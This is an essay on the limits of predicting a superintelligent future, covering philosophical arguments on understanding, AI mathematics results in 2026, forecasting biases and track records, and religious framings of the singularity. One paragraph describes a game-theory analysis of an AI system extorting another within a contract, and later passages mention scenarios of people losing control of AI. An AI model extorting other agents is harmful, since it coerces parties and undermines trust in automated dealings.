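Wolpert argues that even when mathematicians study infinitely long sentences, they do so in finite ones, which can only refer to the infinite objects. His own essay is also a finite string of symbols, so by the same argument it may be missing something that would overturn it. He accepts this, and notes that mathematicians keep proving theorems even though they cannot prove, within their own system, that it is free of contradictions. These arguments make it possible that people cannot understand much of reality, but they don't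 show how likely that is.

The argument also shows less of a difference between people and machines than it first seems to. A digital computer works only with finite strings of symbols. If a superintelligence runs on digital computers, then its concepts, plans and messages to other machines are finite strings as well. Much of reality may be impossible to capture in such strings, but it would be as inaccessible to the machine as to us. The machine's advantage would be one of capacity rather than form, since it could handle more strings and longer ones.

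Wolpert gives what he calls a "partial, sort-of, sideways answer" to whether people can learn anything about what they cannot imagine. People might establish that some things are beyond them by building a computer that can do what no ordinary computer can, or by extending their brains with implants. They might ask whales or extraterrestrials, if they learn to talk to either. He also thinks it likely that our successors, whether biological or artificial, will arrive within 50 to 100 years with far greater mental powers, and that people will die out soon afterwards. People could ask these successors before dying out.

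That answer would probably come too late for a planner, because these successors are what people are trying to plan for. It would help only if the transition were slow enough for people to question early successors while they still had choices to make.

Wolpert expects the singularity to come from networks of AI systems that make contracts with one another, and thinks people will be unable to predict, even in theory, what such networks do. The contracts are computer programs, so this is the argument from the halting problem again, and it doesn't rule out predictions about particular contracts. For example, Wolpert and his colleague James Bono used ordinary game theory to analyze a bizarre form of extortion involving one such contract. A and B are about to carry out the contract when a third system, C, threatens to give A money afterwards unless A pays C now. The threat can work because the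 size of the gift would depend on what A does, and B, knowing this, would behave differently, perhaps to A's disadvantage.

### Having a true theory without grasping it

McGinn's evidence for closure is mostly bewilderment. When he tries to see how grey matter could produce experience, every explanation seems bizarre. Vlerick and Boudry object that this concerns only one of two things that people mean by "understanding". To understand part of the world is to have a true and coherent account of it. To understand a theory is to grasp it, so that it makes intuitive sense. People can do either without the other, which gives four combinations:

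- People can have a true theory that makes sense to them. Most people now accept without strain that microscopic organisms can kill them, although the idea was deeply counterintuitive when scientists first suggested it.
- People can have a true theory that they cannot grasp. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in two places at once. Physicists who cannot picture this can still calculate with it, just as mathematicians handle infinity in equations without being able to imagine infinite space.
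- People can grasp a false theory while the true one is out of reach. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, was easy to follow and wrong. It is an imperfect example, because astronomers later found the right theory. McGinn would say that philosophers who think they have explained consciousness are in this position permanently.
- People can be unable to find the true theory and unable to grasp it even if somebody handed it to them. A dog is in this position with electrons, and McGinn thinks humans are in it with consciousness.

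McGinn overlooks the possibility that people could find a true theory without being able to grasp it, so he treats the failure to grasp an answer as proof that nobody can find one. Yet he grants that people have access to modern physics, which is about as counterintuitive as a theory can be. Vlerick and Boudry leave open whether human minds have limits, but argue that a feeling of mystery is poor evidence of one.

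A planner needs a true account of how present choices affect later outcomes, but often doesn't need to feel that they understand it. Engineers have built lasers using quantum mechanics, which makes no intuitive sense to most of them. A planner is worst off with a clear, satisfying but false picture, because they see no sign that anything is wrong.

Physicists trust quantum mechanics without understanding it because experiments keep confirming it, but nobody can run experiments on the singularity before it happens.

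Closure also harms a planner less when events are regular. A dog with no concept of a wage can still predict its dinner, because dinner comes regularly. It cannot predict that the family will move house, because the reasons involve mortgages and job offers, but the move will change its life. Wolpert similarly points out that something people cannot conceive of may still have large effects on what they observe. A planner can therefore manage without understanding how a superintelligent society works, as long as the things people care about remain regular. If they do not, people may be hit by changes whose causes they could not have described.

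### Goldfish and universal explainers

Vinge compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that this assumes a scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand another far above it. In his view, a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract thought, not because the gap is so large. People have a general language in which they can state and examine an enormous range of claims. Hanson's example was quantum computers, an unfamiliar kind of thinking machine that researchers had learned a great deal about in a few years of serious work.

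The physicist David Deutsch goes further in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. If a problem needs more speed or memory than a brain has, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. An AI that could create explanations would also be a universal explainer, so it would not differ in kind from a human. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch thinks that accepting this is like going back to a belief in magic.

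In *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a review for Scientific American, the science writer John Horgan sided with Rees. He argued that people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, although it makes reality seem less comprehensible. The evolutionary argument has some force against Deutsch. The argument from quantum mechanics is weaker, because people found a successful theory even though they struggle to grasp it, which shows a limit on intuition rather than the limit on knowledge that worried Rees.

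Capacity is a more serious problem for Deutsch's argument. A universal computer can run any program only if it has unlimited time and memory, and people have neither. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. Developers already train AI systems on trillions of words. Pencil and paper extend human memory, but a person who works through a long calculation step by step may have no idea what the result means. If the full explanation of something takes longer than a lifetime to read, being able to understand it in principle makes little practical difference.

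Much of science consists of shortening explanations, but a count of binary strings shows that this has limits. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, and fewer than 2^(n−k) possible descriptions that are more than k digits shorter. So fewer than one string in 2^k has such a description, which for k = 10 is fewer than one in a thousand. Most of what people study is far from random and can be shortened much more than this. Still, universality does not guarantee that every truth about a superintelligent world has a version short enough for a person to hold in mind.

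Hanson can partly answer this objection, since he noted that groups of people already understand and manage systems that no single person could. But a group also has limited time, and someone has to combine what its members understand before anyone can act on it. Hanson's claim that people can understand the *general* nature of other minds is more defensible than Deutsch's claim that they can understand everything. An auditor can establish that a bank owes more than it owns without following every transaction, and a constraint on a superintelligent society might likewise be short enough to understand even if a full description of that society is not.

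### What mathematicians could follow in 2026

OpenAI's October 2026 release left mathematicians to understand a great deal of work they had not produced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counted 722 papers, about 45% of which included some code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

One result was about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and researchers had spent decades trying to find the smallest possible ω. The school method has ω = 3. By 2024 the best known value was about 2.371, and on 2 October OpenAI lowered it to 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, these values give a trillion steps, about three billion, and one billion.

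People quickly understood and extended the result. OpenAI had proved that methods this fast exist but had not constructed one. Pass built one explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) and published a self-contained proof on 30 October. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that Houxi Lü extended the key step, and that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam generalised the result and proved that this kind of argument can never give an exponent below 9/4.

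Some of the new ideas also turned out to be easy to state. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the central idea of each result in the release in a few lines, with a verdict on whether it is new or a combination of known ones. In one proof, about the ionization of atoms, the new idea is to ask what follows if somebody has made blurred measurements of where the electrons are, without knowing which electron is which. The idea can be stated in a sentence, though working out the details takes an expert.

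Other results were harder to understand. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, so their hard question was whether it proved the right theorem. OpenAI's formal statement was at first a bit too weak, so they devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The formal version has about a million lines, which would take a person about 347 days to read at one line every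 ten seconds for eight hours a day.

The committee therefore had good reason to believe a result whose proof it did not fully understand, much as physicists do with quantum mechanics. Nothing suggests that the proof will always be beyond human understanding. It builds on methods that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s.

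Mathematicians were also still trying to follow OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the formal proof did not match the written paper. In OpenAI's long November paper on matrices, two computer scientists noticed an important result about circuits that the company had not announced. One of them, Or Zamir, doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had seen its significance before publication, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

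These cases count against the view that people are to advanced machines as goldfish are to people, since people re-proved a machine's theorem in four weeks. However, they understood the results only after machines had found them. Pass knew that 9/4 was achievable and had OpenAI's paper to study, which removed most of the search. People planning before the singularity have no such answer to work from. The mathematicians also started with questions and a language that came from people, and the systems that answered were not superintelligences. A superintelligence might pursue questions that nobody has thought of, and it need not write up its reasoning for us.

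Many researchers expected ω to be 2, but in November OpenAI released a proof, formalised in Lean, that it is exactly 9/4. Although decades of earlier work had not produced the right forecast, researchers had already proved that ω lies between 2 and about 2.371, a range that includes the true value.

### What it would be like to live there

In 1998 Bostrom distinguished between not knowing what posthumans would be like and not being able to imagine living as one, which people confuse when they call posthumans incomprehensible. If posthumans had experiences far more blissful than any human has had, nobody today could know how those felt, even with accurate abstract knowledge of the future. In that respect posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But Bostrom thought that people could usefully predict many aspects of how posthumans would think and behave.

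People can predict some of what a creature will do without being able to imagine its experience. No person knows what it feels like to find a moth by listening for echoes, as a bat does. Biologists can still predict that the bat will call faster as it closes in, because they know what information it needs and how quickly the moth can move. But being able to predict behaviour does not settle whether anyone can judge a life to be good without being able to imagine it.

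Not knowing how something feels can still make its behaviour harder to predict. People usually predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. You know that your neighbour will be angry if you scratch her car because you would be angry too. This works badly for bats, so biologists have had to use careful measurement instead. It may work just as badly for a superintelligence, which nobody can measure before it exists. A planner would therefore have to rely on general theories about minds and resist asking what a person would do.

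## How well do people judge distant and drastic change?

Planners who stop asking what a person would do in a superintelligence's place must still judge how likely various outcomes are. Psychologists have found several mistakes people make in such judgments. Their experiments concern floods, epidemics and favourite bands, but people are likely to make the same mistakes about a superintelligent future.

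### Stories that seem too likely

In April 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half judged how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. Any flood in California is also a flood in North America, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first. Yet the typical estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake flood and 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

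Professionals made the same mistake. That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom made forecasts for a living. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and typically said 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and typically said 0.47%, more than three times as much.

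Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. The probability that A and B both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B | A)

which can never exceed P(A). The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to believe in, although adding a condition can only make the whole story less likely.

To test whether the conjunction fallacy arises only because people use the word "probable" loosely, Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet that never mentioned probability. Students would win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could win only if the shorter one won as well. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. But when the researchers showed other students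 an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument. Later researchers have reproduced the fallacy many times. It is much less common when people are asked for the number of cases out of a hundred, and researchers disagree more about its cause than about whether it exists.

We should therefore expect a story about superintelligence to seem more likely when it names a company, a year and a motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposes in *Burdensome Details* that we require separate evidence for each detail. When a futurist's story includes China and an arms race, for example, he asks how the futurist knows that it will be China.

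The arithmetic is harsh. Suppose that a scenario has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. At 90% a step it is still only 35%, and for the scenario to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 93%. A reader who finds every step convincing will probably find the story convincing, and will be wrong about nine times in ten.

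Multiplying probabilities can also make an outcome look far too unlikely. In August 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. An even chance at each stage gives 1/64, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be well above a half.

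An outcome can be likely even when each way it could come about is unlikely. If 20 stories end with people losing control of AI, no two of them can both happen, and each has a 2% chance, then the chance of losing control is 40%, though each story is almost certainly false. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when it needs a series of likely steps, and to underestimate the chance of a failure that can happen in many unlikely ways. A plan with ten independent safeguards that must all hold, each with a 95% chance of holding, has about a 40% chance of failing.

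### What a detailed scenario is good for

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, *AI 2027* argues that AI systems will soon reach human-level intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves, and that superhuman systems will greatly speed up science and economic growth. The scenario is a dated story with dozens of steps, so the chance that events will follow it exactly is close to zero.

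The story can also test whether a set of beliefs is consistent, so that objection would be serious only if its sole purpose were to predict events. Someone who expects superhuman AI programmers within two years should be able to say which chips they will run on, who will pay for the electricity, and what rival companies and governments will do in the meantime. Writing down dated answers exposes contradictions that are hard to see in a general statement, such as two companies each needing most of the world's supply of chips. Kokotajlo also runs role-playing exercises, in which the person playing a government may refuse to do what a scenario's writer had assumed it would. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to judging an event's probability by how good the story sounds.

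A detailed scenario is also easy to check. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that *AI 2027* predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which made it one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at.

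Todd adds that the story follows the timeline its authors thought most likely, and that this timeline is earlier than their median, the date they thought events were equally likely to come before or after. This gap is normal for projects that can run very late but only a little early. For example, a house that will most likely take one year to build cannot take less than six months but might take five years, so the median is more than a year.

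The test of consistency works best for the years before superintelligence. An author can check a story about 2026 against budgets and power stations. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people keep control. The same check is little help in choosing between them, because nobody can list what a superintelligence could do.

### Growth that people extend too slowly

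In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before. The participants had to estimate what the index would be five years after the last figure. If growth continued at the same rate, it would be about 22,000. Nine in ten participants gave less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Timmers described the typical error in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were about

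e^(βb)

where β is usually below 0.2. The pollution index has b = 1. With β = 0.2, a person multiplies by about 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and after five years reaches about 400.

*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and treats it as an example of how easily even experienced researchers misjudge exponential growth. Other studies have also found the effect. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans in March 2020 how many Covid-19 cases the country had had on each of the past five days. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating the growth over the period by 45.7%. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, another experiment from the epidemic, 122 people extended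 curves on graphs and again greatly underestimated the growth.

The bias is fairly easy to reduce. When Lammers and colleagues told some participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this, those participants' estimates became more accurate. In a further experiment, everyone knew the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Those who worked it out in five steps of three days gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go. People also did better when a graph had a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. Restating growth as decline helps too. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people extended falling series much better than rising ones. A planner could ask how quickly the price of a fixed amount of computing is falling, instead of how quickly computing per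 dollar is rising.

In AI, this bias should make people think superintelligence is further off than it is. If an ability doubles every year, then five years before it reaches a given level it is only about 3% of the way there, and someone who extrapolates in a straight line will expect to wait many more decades. Todd admits to a version of this mistake in his own forecasts, where he had not fully appreciated that on such a curve a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. But expecting doublings is only right while growth stays exponential, and near the top of an S-shaped curve it leads people to predict far too much.

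### Distant events in outline

In the 1990s Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to study how distance in time changes the way people think. They asked people to imagine doing an activity, such as reading a science-fiction book, either tomorrow or next year, and to describe it. People tended to mention turning the pages if they imagined reading the book tomorrow, and broadening their horizons if they imagined reading it next year. Students choosing an assignment for later in the term cared more about how interesting it was, and less about how difficult it was, than students choosing one for the following week. Liberman and Trope concluded that people think about near events in terms of concrete details and means, and about distant events in terms of general features and purposes.

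If this theory is right, people discussing a superintelligent future will talk mostly about purposes, such as freedom, abundance or the survival of humanity, and say little about practical details, such as who maintains the machines and who can switch them off. They will also agree too readily. Two people may both want AI to "empower humanity" and find out only when they write a law that one meant voters and the other meant shareholders. Robin Hanson has used the theory to explain why talk about the far future so easily turns into a statement of the speaker's values.

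The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once seemed. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined the results of more than 200 experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed this literature, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that both the effect and the evidence for it had been substantially overestimated. A planner can still check a proposal for missing details, but shouldn't rely much on the theory to explain other people's mistakes.

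Abstract thinking is not always a fault. A constraint is an abstract statement, and someone who thinks about the far future in outline may be quicker to notice what holds across many possible versions of it.

### Expecting to stay the same

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. In the largest study, 7,519 of them filled in a personality questionnaire as themselves, then again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the last one. If 30-year-olds predict little change by 40, but 40-year-olds report a lot of change since 30, one of the groups is probably wrong. Studies of values and of preferences, such as a favourite food or a best friend, gave the same result.

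The mistake could cost people money. The researchers asked some people what they would pay today to see their current favourite band play in ten years, and the average was $129. They asked others what they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago play next week, and the average was $80.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memories of change when it needed measurements. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer in a separate survey, in which 3,808 Americans took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.52. Among the study's participants, present and remembered personality correlated at 0.51, so people seemed to remember the right amount of change. Present and predicted personality correlated at 0.65, which means they expected too little change. The comparison is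 rough because the survey used different people and a different test.

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, studied a different question with better data. They used three rounds of interviews with 2,390 Americans, about nine years apart, to compare each person's prediction with what that person later reported. When people predicted how their satisfaction with life would change, 37.7% were accurate, 26.4% expected too much change and 35.9% expected too little. Harris and Busseri stressed that most people did not expect too little. Still, more people expected too little change than too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews, and Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, stood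 by their original conclusion.

The illusion seems strongest for personality. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compared people's beliefs about change with studies that had followed other people for years. People underestimated change in the main personality traits in at least 90% of comparisons, but in only 14% to 43% for identity, health, leisure and social life.

People who expect to stay the same may assume their descendants will hold today's values, and give up too much to preserve them. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people expect to stay the same partly because they find it hard to imagine how they will change, and may take this difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. This explanation applies well beyond personality. Bostrom finds a similar assumption in how many people picture humanity's future, with new gadgets and new politics but the same basic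 conditions of life. He thinks this is implausible because it would mean that humanity happened to reach its final condition only recently, at a time when things seem to be changing faster than ever.

### Forecasts over decades

A record of real forecasts adds to the experiments by showing how often people go wrong. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed completely about how the cold war was going. Tetlock later reported in a book on 284 experts that they often did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that things will stay as they are.

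Some of Tetlock's experts also made forecasts for 25 years ahead, which he and his colleagues scored in 2023. In 1988 and 1997, these experts had judged whether particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change. Specialists on nuclear proliferation did better than experts on other subjects, but specialists on borders had no such advantage, and accuracy on borders also fell faster as the questions reached further ahead. So specialist knowledge can improve forecasts 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. However, Tetlock and his colleagues had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. To do as well as the proliferation specialists, a planner would have to find something that will still change slowly after superintelligence arrives.

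Long-range forecasts often fail because one of their assumptions is wrong. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow the food supply and keep the poor at subsistence, and Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in 1968. Bostrom explains that economies grew faster, and populations more slowly, than such writers expected. Malthus reasoned soundly about what happens when population outgrows food, but he was wrong about birth rates, which fell sharply as countries became rich.

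In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research collected predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made in essays and interviews, and scored the ones that were clear enough to check. A little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. These figures are hard to interpret, because a writer can get a high score by predicting things that everybody expects. Still, someone guessing at random among all the things that might be invented would be right less often than Asimov or Clarke.

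Predicting what people will be able to do may be easier than predicting when. Bostrom conjectures that if research continues for long enough, people will gain every important ability that technology could give them, whatever order they develop the technologies in. If so, someone could correctly predict that a machine will be built but get the date wrong by a century.

Predictions of when machines will match human intelligence inspire little confidence. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs, and new predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. Herbert Simon, who studied the limits of human reasoning, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do within twenty years.

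Vinge did better than most. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and at the end of 2026 four years remain. His 25-year window was easier to hit than a single date. The prediction is also compatible with his belief in a wall, because it concerns only how far away the wall is.

### Forecasts of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for months and revised them, but the two groups hardly moved closer together. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put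 it at 3%.

The institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025. Overall, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, but both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists gave 24.6%.

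The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who regularly answer questions about AI. In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took what those leaders expected within six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have done quite well.

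| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
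| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven, came out in September 2026. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted one in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

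People underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, but judged better how little this would at first change the wider economy. Most forecasters, Todd among them, expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now, and they were right. Todd thinks he may have overestimated AI revenue, which he forecast would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Several of the failures in the table also share a single cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so when the new one held, he was too low on several questions at once.

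### A bias is easier to deal with than noise

A forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction can do something about it. Take the average of the squared errors as a measure of how bad a set of forecasts is. It has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The average error is the bias, and the variance measures how much the errors scatter around that average. Suppose one forecaster predicts three test scores and is too low by 8, 10 and 12 points. The average squared error is about 103, of which 100 comes from the bias. If the forecaster adds 10 points to each prediction, the average squared error falls to about 3. Another forecaster is too high by 8 and 10 points on two scores and too low by 12 on the third. The average squared error is also about 103, but the bias is only 2 points, so removing it hardly helps. The unpredictability thesis depends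 on errors like the second forecaster's, and the recent errors about AI look more like the first's. Todd reports that he corrected for his mistakes at the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate.

Correcting forecasts for a past bias is only safe if the bias lasts, and over 60 years AI forecasts have erred in both directions. Simon's 1965 forecast was far too early, but someone who had learned from his generation's failures to add a few decades to every date would have done very badly in 2025. People who now learn to expect AI sooner than forecasters say may also be wrong if progress slows.

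Nobody knows how much of the remaining error better methods could remove. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. So part of what looks like unpredictability to most people is lack of skill. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting competition, for the first time. If AI forecasters soon stop improving, they and the best people may have reached a limit on how far anyone can predict world events. Daniel Reeves thinks this is likely, because in a 2010 study he co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3 to 6%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately make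 results hard to predict, with salary caps and evenly matched teams, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

All these scores come from questions that somebody thought to ask and could later settle, in a world of elections, companies and states. None of them concerns a world run by minds more capable than the forecasters. People also can't simply trust whoever has the best short-term record, because in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the early questions had little relation to participants' beliefs about extinction.

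A planner choosing between two actions also needs to forecast what would follow from each. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional questions like these first on its list of things they have yet to show they can do. Such forecasts are hard to score, because only one of the two actions ever happens. If governments agree to slow AI down and the singularity goes well, nobody will be able to check how it would have gone without the agreement.

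## How do religion, fiction and ideas of progress shape what people expect?

When nobody can check a forecast, people tend to fall back on stories they already know. A frame is an inherited story or set of assumptions that determines which futures seem natural and which questions people ask. Someone who brings a frame to the singularity has an outcome in mind before looking at any evidence. A reader of *Frankenstein*, for example, already expects a reckless inventor, a resentful creature and a disaster, and may ask who is to blame before asking what the machine can do.

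A person can misjudge exponential growth alone in a laboratory. People learn frames from one another, so those who share a frame tend to go wrong in the same direction, and averaging their opinions doesn't help much. Suppose that n people make forecasts, that each person's error has variance σ², and that a share ρ of this variance is common to everybody. The error of the average then has variance

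σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Suppose 100 people guess the date of the singularity and each is typically off by ten years. If their errors are independent, the average guess is typically off by one year. If half the variance in their errors comes from a story they all grew up with, the average guess is typically off by about seven years, and asking a million more people would barely improve it.

### Salvation by machine

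Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that some of the best-known predictions about AI have the structure of ancient prophecies about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci picks out three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: believers feel alienated in this world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect purified bodies to live in it. He finds all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, sets out the comparison in more detail:

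| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil rules and good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, forgetful and mortal |
| What is coming soon | God's new kingdom | A virtual world of transcendently intelligent machines |
| What happens to people | They receive glorified bodies and live for ever | They copy their minds into machines and live for ever |
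| What happens to the dead | God raises them | Powerful computers simulate them |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there |

People still tell this story. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes people who promise that technology will repair a broken world, extend the body's life and free the mind from matter.

The likeness is close for Moravec and Kurzweil but looser for other writers. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, so he wasn't promising paradise. Geraci (2024), in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, points out that ancient believers were optimists because they expected the end of this world to open the way to a better one. Predictions of doom,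 and films in which machines kill everybody, leave out that better world.

Some people who took the singularity seriously noticed its resemblance to religion well before Geraci. In Hanson's 1998 symposium, Damien Broderick regretted that the predicted dates fell so close to those of religious prophets. Sandberg complained that the idea fitted people's minds too well, and that those who saw it as destiny came to feel helpless. The science-fiction writer David Brin counted it among many hopes of transcendence, including Marxism, eugenics and the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter, and noted that such hopes often come with contempt for present society.

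Brin then said he believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save people. That is a reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely. His example shows that a person can know the history of a way of thinking and still reason within it.

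### Minds that a writer can write

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their identity in the process.
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear that nobody will need them.
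- They hope that machines will fulfil their desires, and fear that people will then have no use for one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will turn on them.

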